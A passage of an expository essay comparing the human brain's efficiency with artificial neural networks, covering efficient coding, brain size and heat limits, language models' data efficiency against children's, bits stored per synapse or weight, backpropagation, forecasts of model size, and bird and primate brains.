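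### Efficient coding

Researchers apply the same method to the signals that neurons send. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the early stages of the senses remove redundancy, so that neurons don't use spikes to signal what the brain could have predicted. This idea is called efficient coding. For example, neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so an eye that signalled the brightness of every point separately would send mostly redundant information.

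In bright light, an efficient retina should therefore signal how each point differs from its surroundings. In dim light, where noise is the larger problem, it should average neighbouring points. Retinal cells do roughly this, but physiologists knew much of it before the theory existed. A stricter test came in 1981, when Simon Laughlin measured how often different contrasts occur in natural scenes. A neuron with a limited range of responses carries the most information if it uses every part of that range equally often. The measured contrasts therefore determine the best response curve, with nothing left to adjust, and the responses of cells in the fly's eye matched it closely.

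The human retina also compresses visual information a great deal. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a single cone can carry about 270 bits a second, so the eye's 6 million cones can carry 1.6 billion. The optic nerve has a million axons and, at 50 spikes a second and 2 bits a spike, can carry at most 100 million bits a second, a sixteenth of the cones' capacity.

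In the guinea pig's retina, each spike carries less information when a cell fires faster, according to *Why a Bigger Brain?*, a chapter of Sterling and Laughlin's book. Faster firing also needs a wider axon. Doubling the rate doubles the width, which quadruples the axon's volume and energy supply. The design that uses the least space and energy therefore sends only the information the brain needs, at the lowest adequate rate, and real optic nerves consist mostly of thin axons that fire at low rates.

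The first visual area of the cortex, V1, contains cells that respond to edges at a particular place and angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe small patches of natural photographs with as few active units as possible, and its units came to respond to edges much as V1 cells do. *Brain Efficiency* adds that artificial networks trained on images usually learn similar features in their first layer, so reliably that their absence often means a mistake in the program. This is good evidence that edge detectors suit natural images. But because so many training goals produce them, finding them in V1 doesn't reveal what the cortex minimises, or whether it uses a sensible number of neurons.

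Beyond the early visual system, researchers rarely know what a network is meant to encode. In eLife, Koren and colleagues tested whether models designed for efficient coding within biological and physical limits behave like real cortical networks. The models agreed with the activity, organisation and connections of real cells. However, they were too simple to cover more complex kinds of processing, and a less efficient model might also agree with the data.

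### Why not a larger or faster brain?

Even if birth set no limit on head size, a larger brain would have longer delays in its wiring. If a brain doubled in every dimension, its signals would have twice as far to go and would need to travel twice as fast to arrive in the same time. If speed grows with the square root of an axon's width, each axon would have to be four times as wide. It would then have 16 times the cross-section and twice the length, or 32 times the volume, in a brain with only eight times the volume.

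Myelinated axons do better than unmyelinated ones because their conduction speed grows roughly in proportion to their width. If the brain doubled in every dimension, these axons would need eight times the volume to keep signal delays the same, and the brain's volume would also grow eightfold. But a larger brain usually has more neurons, which need axons of their own.

In real brains, greater size involves compromises. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, an updated version of Fox's article, reports that larger brains have slower communication, sparser connections and a greater share of their volume taken up by wiring. Signals take over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Larger brains also divide into more specialised areas, which reduces the need for long connections.

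Noise in thin axons limits how small everything can be made. The thinnest axons probably already fire about six accidental spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than 100.

Limits like these can depend on the kind of neuron, so someone who had studied only rodents might have concluded that a human brain was impossible. Rodents with larger brains have larger neurons, and by that rule a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. In primates, most neurons in the cortex stay small in larger brains, and a human brain with that many neurons weighs 1.4 kilograms.

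Heat is more of a problem for a small brain than for a large one. Blood carries away most of the brain's heat. Around three-quarters of a litre flows through the brain each minute, and 20 watts warms it by less than half a degree. A brain a tenth as wide producing the same heat would need the same flow through little more than a millilitre of tissue. Cannell calculates that the brain gives off 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as full sunlight delivers, and would be near boiling point if it lost heat only by radiation. This assumes a surface of 0.01 square metres. A sphere with the brain's volume has about 0.06, so even at 20 watts it would give off only about 340 watts per square metre.

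Running a brain faster would also make it hotter, since more signals a second need more power.

### Slow, large and shallow

Cannell argues that, when little power is available, a slow brain with a large memory is better than a fast one with a small memory. With enough power for 10^14 synaptic operations a second, a brain can run 10^14 synapses once a second or 100,000 synapses a billion times a second. Both perform the same number of operations, but the second brain can store very little.

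Cannell thinks that a learner needs enough memory for its experience, and calculates that human memory capacity matches a lifetime's visual experience. A person takes in about 10 billion glimpses of a million pixels each, which comes to 10^15 bits if each pixel compresses to a tenth of a bit. The brain's 2 × 10^14 synapses, at 5 bits each, can also store 10^15 bits.

A brain with slow parts also has to finish its work in few steps. People recognise complex scenes in 0.1 to 1 second. Each step takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes only ten to a hundred steps, with a vast number of neurons working in parallel at each one. Cannell concludes that the brain uses close to the smallest possible number of steps, and that no machine on ordinary hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain with the same clock speed.

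The first half of this argument explains fairly convincingly why a 20-watt brain is slow, but the claim about steps is weaker. An animal with slow neurons that must react within a second can't use thousands of steps in a row, whether or not its circuits are well designed. Kaiser and Hilgetag recall John von Neumann's argument that brains should also avoid long chains of steps because each step is imprecise and errors build up. Long chains are practical on a chip because its steps are far more reliable. Cannell also bases the conclusion mainly on vision, a task with a long evolutionary history, and concedes that brains are probably inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

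### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister compared how much information people take in with how much they use. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces 10 bits a second. Memorising a pack of cards gives a similar rate. Specifying one of the pack's 52! possible orders takes 226 bits, and a record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits a second. Most of the other activities they list, from laboratory tests to video games, fall between 5 and 50 bits a second.

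A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person does. The senses gather roughly a billion bits a second, 100 million times that rate.

Zheng and Meister reject the idea that people absorb far more information unconsciously. In a classic experiment, kittens grew up seeing only stripes within about 20 degrees of vertical, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. Learning that the stripes' angles cover 40 degrees instead of 180 takes only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits.

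If that is right, Cannell's match between memory and experience looks like a coincidence. At 10 bits a second, a person takes in about 2 × 10^10 bits in 64 years, or 2.5 gigabytes. The synapses could hold 50,000 times as much. The spare capacity might make learning easier or protect memories from damage, but then the need to store everything the eyes see would not explain its size.

The 10 bits measure how many different actions a person could have chosen and leave out the computing needed to choose, so the figure does not show that most neurons are wasted. A chess player with 35 legal moves conveys about 5 bits by making one. A player who thinks for a minute first produces less than a tenth of a bit a second, however much computing went into the move.

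Still, nobody has shown that this work needs billions of neurons. Zheng and Meister see plausible reasons for the brain to use so many neurons to handle the senses and movement, but they see none yet for the large number in the rest of the brain, which deals with the few bits that control behaviour. Until researchers know how few neurons would be enough, they can't say whether the brain's size is near-optimal for thinking.

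### What "optimal given neurons" would mean for machines

Even the best possible brain made of neurons would be optimal only under particular constraints, such as signal speed. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second, or 10 centimetres in a millisecond. Signals in metal wires move at about half the speed of light and cover 150 kilometres in the same time. A machine that only had to match the brain's timing could therefore be larger than a city. It could also use long chains of reliable steps, and its size wouldn't be limited by the width of a mother's pelvis.

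Machines face some of the same trade-offs as the brain. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* (2010) found that computer chips, like human brains and the worm's nervous system, use little wire but not the least possible, because cutting it further would make their networks simpler. Chip designers have faster signals and a larger power supply to work with, so their best compromise between short wires and rich connections can be very different from the brain's.

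## How efficiently the brain learns, compared with artificial neural networks

A brain that uses little energy per operation can still think inefficiently if it performs more operations than a task needs. The energy a thought takes is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations, and the physical limits on energy apply only to the first.

Artificial networks give us a reason to suspect that the brain doesn't need all its connections. Engineers can often prune a trained network, removing most of its weights with almost no loss in performance. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues pruned AlexNet, an image-recognition network, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without making it less accurate. Engineers can also distil a large network by training a smaller one to imitate its outputs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers distilled a group of eight language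 models into a single model with 300 million weights, which kept 83% of the group's advantage over the best ordinary model of that size.

Nobody can prune an adult human brain to see how much of it is necessary. The brain does prune itself, and the density of synapses in the frontal cortex falls by about 40% between early childhood and adulthood, but that doesn't show that all the remaining synapses are needed. The brain's hardware can reasonably be rated the way people rate a chip, by the operations it can perform, however badly a program uses them, but that rating doesn't measure how good the brain's programs are. The brain acquires most of its programs by learning, so it makes sense to compare how much brains and machines learn from the same amount of experience.

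### Words and tokens

American children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence, according to Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Bigger is not always better*. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, put the figure at about 50 million by the age of five, which is a slightly faster rate. At 8 to 10 million words a year, plus some reading, a child would encounter roughly 200 million by the age of 18.

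Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three-quarters of a word in English. The Chinese company Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens for its model *Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reports using more than 32 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* puts the number at 33 trillion. Thirty-three trillion tokens is about 25 trillion words, or 124,000 times as many as an 18-year-old has encountered. At the same pace, a person would need more than two million years to encounter that many.

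### What the ratio leaves out

People also learn by seeing and acting. Cannell estimates that a person takes in 10^15 bits of visual experience over 64 years, or 2.8 × 10^14 bits by the age of 18. At 10 bits per word, the figure in *Brain Efficiency*, DeepSeek's 25 trillion words come to 2.5 × 10^14 bits. By this count, the teenager and the model have learned from almost the same amount of data.

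But sight probably doesn't explain much of how children learn language from so few words. Children born blind still learn to speak well, and Zheng and Meister argue that people absorb only a tiny part of what their eyes take in. Pictures haven't helped small language models much so far either. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that models using both text and images remain difficult to train and generally score lower than text-only models.

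A better defense of the models is that they learn far more subjects than a person does. Their training text covers dozens of languages, and 17% of the training text for Meta's Llama 3 was computer code. If a model learned as much as a thousand people with different languages and professions, the ratio per person would fall from 124,000 to 124. The thousand is only an illustration, since nobody has a good way to count how many people's knowledge a model has.

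The quality of the text matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies mixed with junk text. When seven-eighths of the tokens were junk, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the junk. When a marker preceded every useful passage, they stored half as much. Each useful fact appeared 100 times in training in both cases. So a model trained on internet text may need a lot of data partly because much of the internet is junk.

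Evolution might count as training that a child has already had, which would make the comparison unfair to machines. The genome is too small to hold much of what people know, but it could supply a good way of learning, or a brain that already expects objects, faces and speech. But if evolution has given people a better way of learning, that is an advantage machines lack, and it doesn't make the comparison unfair.

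If evolution counts as training, perhaps we should compare a model's training with evolution and childhood together, and an adult's learning with what a model learns after training. A trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that models develop the internal machinery for this only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, around ten to twenty times the number of words an 18-year-old has encountered. This kind of learning also doesn't change the model's weights, so the model starts again in the next conversation unless the examples have been saved.

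### Learning from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge avoids some of these difficulties by limiting the training data. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The most common test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a correct sentence and one with a mistake, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

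GPT-BERT, the best model that Bazin and colleagues review, scored 81% on ordinary grammar after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and a group's majority answer is right 96% of the time. A model trained on about as many words as a child hears therefore approaches human performance on ordinary grammar.

A small language model does much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. PoSH-Bench tests constructions that linguists cite to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. A small GPT-2-type model scored 65% after training on 10 million words. It did little better than chance on forming questions, and increasing the training data to 50 million words didn't help.

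| Test | Words in training data | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLiMP, GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| BLiMP, GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| BLiMP, individual people | | About 90% |
| PoSH-Bench, GPT-2 | 10 million | 65% |

Even these scores may overstate how efficiently the models learn. Most models went through their text several times, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers originally defended this by saying that people can revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this. Since 2025 the rules have allowed at most ten passes. GPT-BERT's training text also included Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a much larger language model, so GPT-BERT benefited indirectly from far more than 100 million words.

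Progress has been slow since then. In the 2025 contest, retrained versions of GPT-BERT were the baseline for the 100-million-word division, and the best of them averaged 63.0 on language tasks, against 58.4 for the winning entry. In May, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) recorded 80.75% as the best English BLiMP score in the multilingual division of the 2026 leaderboard. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71.19% in the 10-million-word division for a model with 12 million weights, close to the 71.66% of a version of GPT-BERT more than twice its size. Entrants have used different data and scoring methods, so small differences between years mean little.

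Knowledge of the world is a bigger problem than grammar. EWoK tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a plausible sentence than to an implausible one, so guessing again scores 50%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that scored 59.54%, the highest in the 100-million-word division at the time. Seeing and acting may well matter more for knowledge of the world than for grammar, because a child can learn that cups fall without being told.

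The kind of text used to train the models has made surprisingly little difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Putting simple sentences before complex ones, as parents roughly do, hasn't consistently helped either. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways.

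### Using more computing to learn from less data

Developers haven't had much reason to make models learn from little text, because text has been cheap and computing expensive. A fairer test of what machines can do would fix the amount of data and allow unlimited computing.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* describes such a test with 200 million tokens. The researchers used larger models, averaged the predictions of several models, and penalised large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual to stop the models from memorising the text. They estimate that the standard method would need about five times as much data to do as well. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that a group of models with 18 billion weights in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion.

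These experiments made the models more like brains in one respect, because a brain has an enormous number of connections for each word a person encounters.

| Learner | Connections or weights | Words | Connections per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person at 18 | 10^14 | 200 million | 500,000 |
| Q Labs' group of models | 1.8 × 10^10 | 75 million | 240 |
| Kimi K2 | 10^12 | 12 trillion | 0.09 |
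| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 × 10^12 | 25 trillion | 0.06 |

At Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain also does about 7,000 times as much computing per word as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does in training, although most of the brain's computing has nothing to do with language. At that rate, a brain performs 5.7 × 10^23 operations in 18 years, or about 3 × 10^15 for every word. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights, 49 billion, for each token. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, or 4 × 10^11 per word.

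Much of the brain's data efficiency may therefore come from its many connections and the computing it can devote to each experience. But a tenfold gain removes only one of the five orders of magnitude between DeepSeek's data and a teenager's, and nobody has shown that the gains can continue far enough to close the rest of the gap.

### Pictures and games

*Brain Efficiency* also compares how brains and machines learn from pictures and games, where Cannell thinks machines have arguably caught up. Image-recognition systems learned from about a million labelled pictures. A person of 32 has seen perhaps a billion images, at one a second, though almost none came with labels. By 2021, a system that had first learned from unlabelled pictures could match a human expert after training on about 100 labelled examples per category. But the machines had an advantage, because they can apply the same weights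 to every part of a picture, while a brain has to learn separate connections for each part.

The case from the board game Go is weaker. Cannell estimates that a professional plays 40,000 games in ten years of training, and that the program AlphaZero reached champion level after about the same number. But the AlphaZero figure appears to be wrong. Cannell counts 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each as 4 million positions, when the product is 400 million. At 100 positions per game, that is 4 million games, a hundred times as many as the professional played.

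Even if people and AlphaZero played the same number of games, people would probably learn more from each position they imagine. AlphaZero looks ahead through many possible continuations before each move, and Cannell thinks a human player imagines at least ten times fewer. People probably also learn more per imagined move than EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level from two hours of play but rehearsed a huge number of imagined moves.

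### How much a connection stores

Synapses and weights both store learned information, so researchers have tried to measure how many bits each can hold. Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015) compared pairs of synapses in a rat's hippocampus that joined the same axon to the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes was probably noise. The differences were small enough for 26 distinguishable sizes to fit into the full range, which means a synapse's size could store about 4.7 bits (log2 of 26).

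Later work by overlapping teams found that the figure varies across the hippocampus. Cailey Bromer and colleagues (2018) measured 2.7 bits in another region, rising to 3.7 after they stimulated it strongly. Mohammad Samavat and colleagues (2024) returned to the original region with a different method and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random strings, which contain no patterns and so can only be memorised. As the researchers added data, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 raised this limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

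Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual knowledge a model could store and use to answer questions. Their models stored 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) later found about 0.8 bits per weight in an experiment with random labels. The amount stored depends on the model, the data and the training method.

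Bartol's 4.7 bits and Morris's 3.6 measure different things. Bartol and colleagues counted how many sizes a synapse can have, which limits what it can store, while Morris's figure is how much a model actually stores per weight. The equivalent of Bartol's figure for a 16-bit weight is 16 bits, of which the model uses three or four. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding weights to 8 bits did no harm, so those models used about a quarter of the available precision. If the brain used the same fraction, it would store a little over 1 bit per synapse.

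The brain may store much less information per connection than a language model does. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, a person takes in only 0.0002 bits per synapse over a lifetime. A language model that stores 2 bits per weight holds 10,000 times as much in each connection. The brain's figure is very rough and leaves out whatever the genome supplied, but it would have to be too low by several orders of magnitude for the brain to store more per connection.

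*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026 on obscure facts. At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones. Reasoning has improved at a given size, which makes sense because a model can often replace many examples with one procedure, but it can't work out the year a particular museum was founded.

### Backpropagation

Almost all modern neural networks learn by backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. Suppose a network is a chain of two connections, with weights of 3 and 0.5. An input of 2 becomes 2 × 3 = 6 and then 6 × 0.5 = 3. If the right answer is 4, the output is too low by 1.

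Raising the second weight by a small amount raises the output by six times that amount, because the number arriving there is 6. Raising the first weight by the same amount has a sixth of the effect, because the second connection halves any change. The program therefore corrects the second weight more. With a step of one-hundredth, the weights become 3.01 and 0.56, and the output rises to 3.37. In a real network, the program starts from the error at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, reusing its results, so a single backward pass gives the effect of every weight.

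Neurons probably can't do exactly this. To correct the first weight, the program had to use the second one. No known mechanism carries the strengths of later synapses back to an earlier one, and axons carry spikes in only one direction. A brain could have a second set of connections running backwards, but their strengths would have to keep matching those of the forward connections. Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, made objections like these in 1989.

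Timing is another difficulty. To learn from something that happened ten seconds ago, backpropagation has to work backward through a record of the network's activity since then. Spikes are also a problem. Because a neuron either fires or doesn't, a small change to a synapse often makes no difference, so there is no smooth effect to calculate.

The brain might use an approximation of backpropagation. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) sent errors backwards through fixed, random connections and found that a network could still learn, because its forward weights gradually adjusted to suit the random ones. But this and similar methods did much worse than backpropagation when researchers later tested them on large collections of photographs.

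### Which learns better?

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, spent decades looking for a way the brain might do something similar. In 2023, he told MIT Technology Review that backpropagation may be better than the brain's own method. He reasoned that GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person has, even though it had at most a trillion or so connections and the brain has about 100 trillion.

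The storage figures support Hinton's claim about how much knowledge each connection holds, but they don't show that the learning rule is the reason. A model with few weights and trillions of words to learn from should store a lot in each weight under any reasonable rule. A brain has plenty of synapses and little experience, so using its synapses economically matters less than learning as much as possible from each event. To isolate the effect of the learning rule, someone would have to train the same network on the same data with the model's rule and then with the brain's, but nobody knows what rule the brain uses.

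Others think the brain's unknown learning rule is better. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He accepts that evolution may have prepared people to see and move, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and evolution hasn't had time to prepare them for either. Steven Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that the cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that AI researchers haven't found yet. Bazin and colleagues concluded more cautiously in 2026 that children and language models seem to compute differently.

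I find Sutskever's example more persuasive than the raw ratio of words, [since]

 it concerns skills that are new to both kinds of learner. It still doesn't single out the learning rule. The fivefold and tenfold gains in data efficiency came from systems that used backpropagation throughout, so at least part of the gap has other causes.

The brain could learn better than today's machines and still be far from optimal. *Brain Efficiency* notes that each bit of evidence can at best rule out about half of the remaining possibilities, so every learner needs some minimum amount of data. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi (2019) estimated that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language, mostly the meanings of words. If each word heard provided 10 bits, a perfect learner could in principle get that from 1.25 million words, which a young child hears in about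 six weeks.

No real learner could do it that fast, because speech is repetitive and rare words take years to turn up. But people meet 160 times as many words by age 18, so a learner may be able to do much better than they do.

### Cannell's forecast against the record

In 2022, Cannell extrapolated from GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, and estimated that a language model would need slightly more than 10^14 weights to reach "vague human parity" on benchmarks. That is about as many weights as the brain has synapses. The model would also need to train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person encounters.

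Cannell's forecast for training data has held up well, given its assumptions. Cannell assumed that an older person has met 10 billion words, at five a second for 64 years, and so forecast that models would train on 10^13 to 10^14 words. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were both trained on amounts in that range. But five words a second, day and night, is far more than anyone hears or reads. The models' training data is about five orders of magnitude larger than the 200 million words a person has met by the age of 18.

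Cannell's forecast of 10^14 weights was much too high. Li describes it as widely reported that models have saturated reasoning benchmarks, and those models are far smaller than that. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Kimi (2026) called it the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion weights, which is about a thirty-sixth of Cannell's figure.

The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their parameter counts (parameters are the weights and other numbers that training adjusts). Li estimates them from how many obscure facts a model can recall, with a method calibrated on 93 open models of known size. The largest estimate is 5.3 trillion, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, followed by 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of three either way, and the method underestimates the size of models that often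 refuse to answer. Even three times the largest estimate is about a sixth of 10^14.

Cannell's extrapolation assumed that models would improve mainly by getting bigger and training on more data. Developers have since also trained them to reason at length before answering, which improves results without adding parameters. Cannell had concluded that language models were perhaps as parameter-efficient as the brain. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, they now look considerably more efficient, although the brain also has to use its 10^14 synapses to see, move and run a body.

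## What other species and differences between people show

Comparing brains with each other is simpler than comparing them with machines, because every brain is made of neurons. If selection had brought brains close to a shared optimum, lineages that separated long ago should get similar performance from the same weight of tissue or the same amount of energy. Within a species, inherited differences in ability should be small, or greater ability should bring some disadvantage. Evidence from birds goes against the first prediction, and evidence from people mostly goes against the second.

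### Clever birds with small brains

Crows and parrots have brains of 1 to 25 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. In *Why birds are smart*, Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024) argue that these birds are still about as good at complex thinking as chimpanzees. Ravens, for example, will turn down a small immediate reward for a tool that gets them a larger one the next day. On a set of tests designed for primates, ravens did as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on everything except spatial skills.

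Part of the explanation is that birds pack their neurons tightly. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Crows and parrots also have a larger share of their neurons than primates do in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals.

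| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raven | 10 to 20 g | 1.2 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 400 g | 7.4 billion |
| Human | 1,400 g | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,000 to 5,000 g | 5.6 billion |

A raven still has only a sixth as many of these neurons as a chimpanzee, so tight packing doesn't fully explain how ravens keep up with chimpanzees on the tests. The tests may also miss things that chimpanzees do better. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, warn against inferring intelligence from neuron counts and note that some small-brained fish have abilities comparable to those of large-brained mammals and birds.

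Birds' neurons also use less energy than mammals'. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, measured it in pigeons. They injected ten birds with a radioactive substance similar to glucose, tracked it with a scanner, and divided the brain's glucose consumption by neuron counts from the 2016 work.

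A pigeon brain uses an estimated 0.09 billionths of a watt per neuron. The human brain uses about 0.23, based on 20 watts shared among 86 billion neurons. A gram of pigeon brain uses about as much energy as a gram of human brain (13 milliwatts against 14), but it contains 2.4 times as many neurons.

Researchers disagree about why pigeon neurons use so much less energy than mammal neurons. Smaller neurons have less membrane to charge, and in Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those of Mammals*, Herculano-Houzel says the saving is what she would expect from how densely birds pack their neurons. Von Eugen thinks the difference is too large for neuron size alone to explain. But among the mammals that Herculano-Houzel compared, species with denser neurons didn't use less energy per neuron, so birds have evolved a saving that those mammals lack.

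Birds are also warmer than mammals, and *A short natural history of mental time travels* notes that warmth reduces the energy spikes use. Warmth probably explains little of the difference, because spikes in the mammalian cortex already use close to the minimum energy. In the energy budget by Howarth and colleagues, removing all the excess sodium would save only 4% of signalling energy. Warmth might save more at synapses, which use more energy than spikes.

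Bird neurons may use less energy because each one does less computing. A neuron with a third of the synapses would need roughly a third of the energy without being any more efficient. The scans measured how much energy the neurons used but not how much computing they did, and they covered only pigeons, which learn difficult tasks much more slowly than crows do.

A crow's 15-gram brain would run on about 0.2 watts if it uses energy at the same rate per gram as a pigeon's. A chimpanzee's brain would need nearly 6 watts at the human rate. Some of the extra power controls a larger body, but a thirtyfold difference between animals with similar test results is hard to reconcile with both brains being near-optimal in thinking per joule.

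The bird design may have its own limit, though, because birds' brains stay small even when their bodies are large. An ostrich weighs more than a person but has a brain of about 40 grams. The largest known birds weighed 600 kilograms and had brains of 123 grams. Nobody knows whether a brain built like a crow's would still work well at the size of a human's. The bird design could be better for small brains and the mammal design better for large ones.

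### Similar circuits that evolved separately

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Most of a mammal's cortex has six layers, while much of a bird's pallium looks like clumps. Both contain a similar three-stage circuit, in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Neuroscientists argued for decades about whether birds and mammals had inherited this circuit or evolved it separately.

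Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tracked when and where neurons in sensory circuits form in chicks, mice and geckos. In one of the chick's main circuits, the neurons that receive signals from the senses form first, while in mice other neurons form earlier. The chick's neurons also come from a different part of the embryo's brain. The team concluded that the circuit evolved more than once, because one inherited from a common ancestor should develop in much the same way in both animals.

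Two other studies found both old and new cell types in bird brains. Zaremba and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other cells, with mammals and reptiles, but that the excitatory types outside the hippocampus had diverged. Hecker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. They found a similar pattern, but also some resemblance between the excitatory neurons of birds and mammals.

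In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), Niklas Kempynck, who worked on the comparison of DNA switches, concluded that "we are not this optimal solution to intelligence." The neuroscientist Maria Tosches stressed in the same article that vertebrates have only a limited number of ways to build an intelligent brain.

Selection produced the same basic circuit twice, in birds and in mammals, which is good evidence that the circuit suits animals with vertebrate neurons. But bird and mammal brains differ in the size of their cells, how tightly the cells are packed, how much energy they use and whether they form layers. Octopuses, which solve puzzles and unscrew jars, have brains that are built very differently from both.

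### A scaled-up primate brain

*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) found that the human brain is about what one would expect of a primate with that many neurons, though people once assumed its design had to be special. It has the expected mass and ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere. Some other primates have a higher ratio.

On this view, humans think better than other animals mainly because they have more neurons in the cortex. The elephant is consistent with this, even though its brain is three times the size of ours and has 257 billion neurons. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found 97.5% of those neurons in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Whales are harder to explain, because Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot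 whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a person. They used a different counting method, but their estimate is still hard to reconcile with a simple ranking by cortical neurons.

If the human brain is a larger version of an ordinary primate brain, its abilities are little evidence that selection perfected the design. They suggest that more neurons of the same kind helped, and the scaling rules give no reason to think that adding neurons would stop helping at the human count of 86 billion.

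The human brain also grew recently, from around 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago to about 1,350 today. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that humans got past an energy limit that still constrains the other great apes. A gorilla has about 30 billion neurons and eats for around eight hours a day, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. Cooking may have let our ancestors get more calories in less time. If so, great ape brains were close to a limit, but that limit depended on a diet of raw plants.

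Human brains reached roughly their present size at least 200,000 years ago and have not grown much since. Neanderthal brains became about as large, and *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* says they did so by a separate evolutionary path. That makes it more likely that growth stopped at a real limit. The likely candidates are difficult births, long childhoods and the need for food, none of which limits how well a larger brain would think.

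### How much of the difference is culture?

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans dominate the planet mainly because they learn from each other, and less because of individual brainpower. He says this learning lets useful knowledge build up over generations until it far exceeds what anyone could work out alone.

One of Henrich's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. Burke and Wills had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha, but they didn't know how to prepare nardoo safely, and both died.

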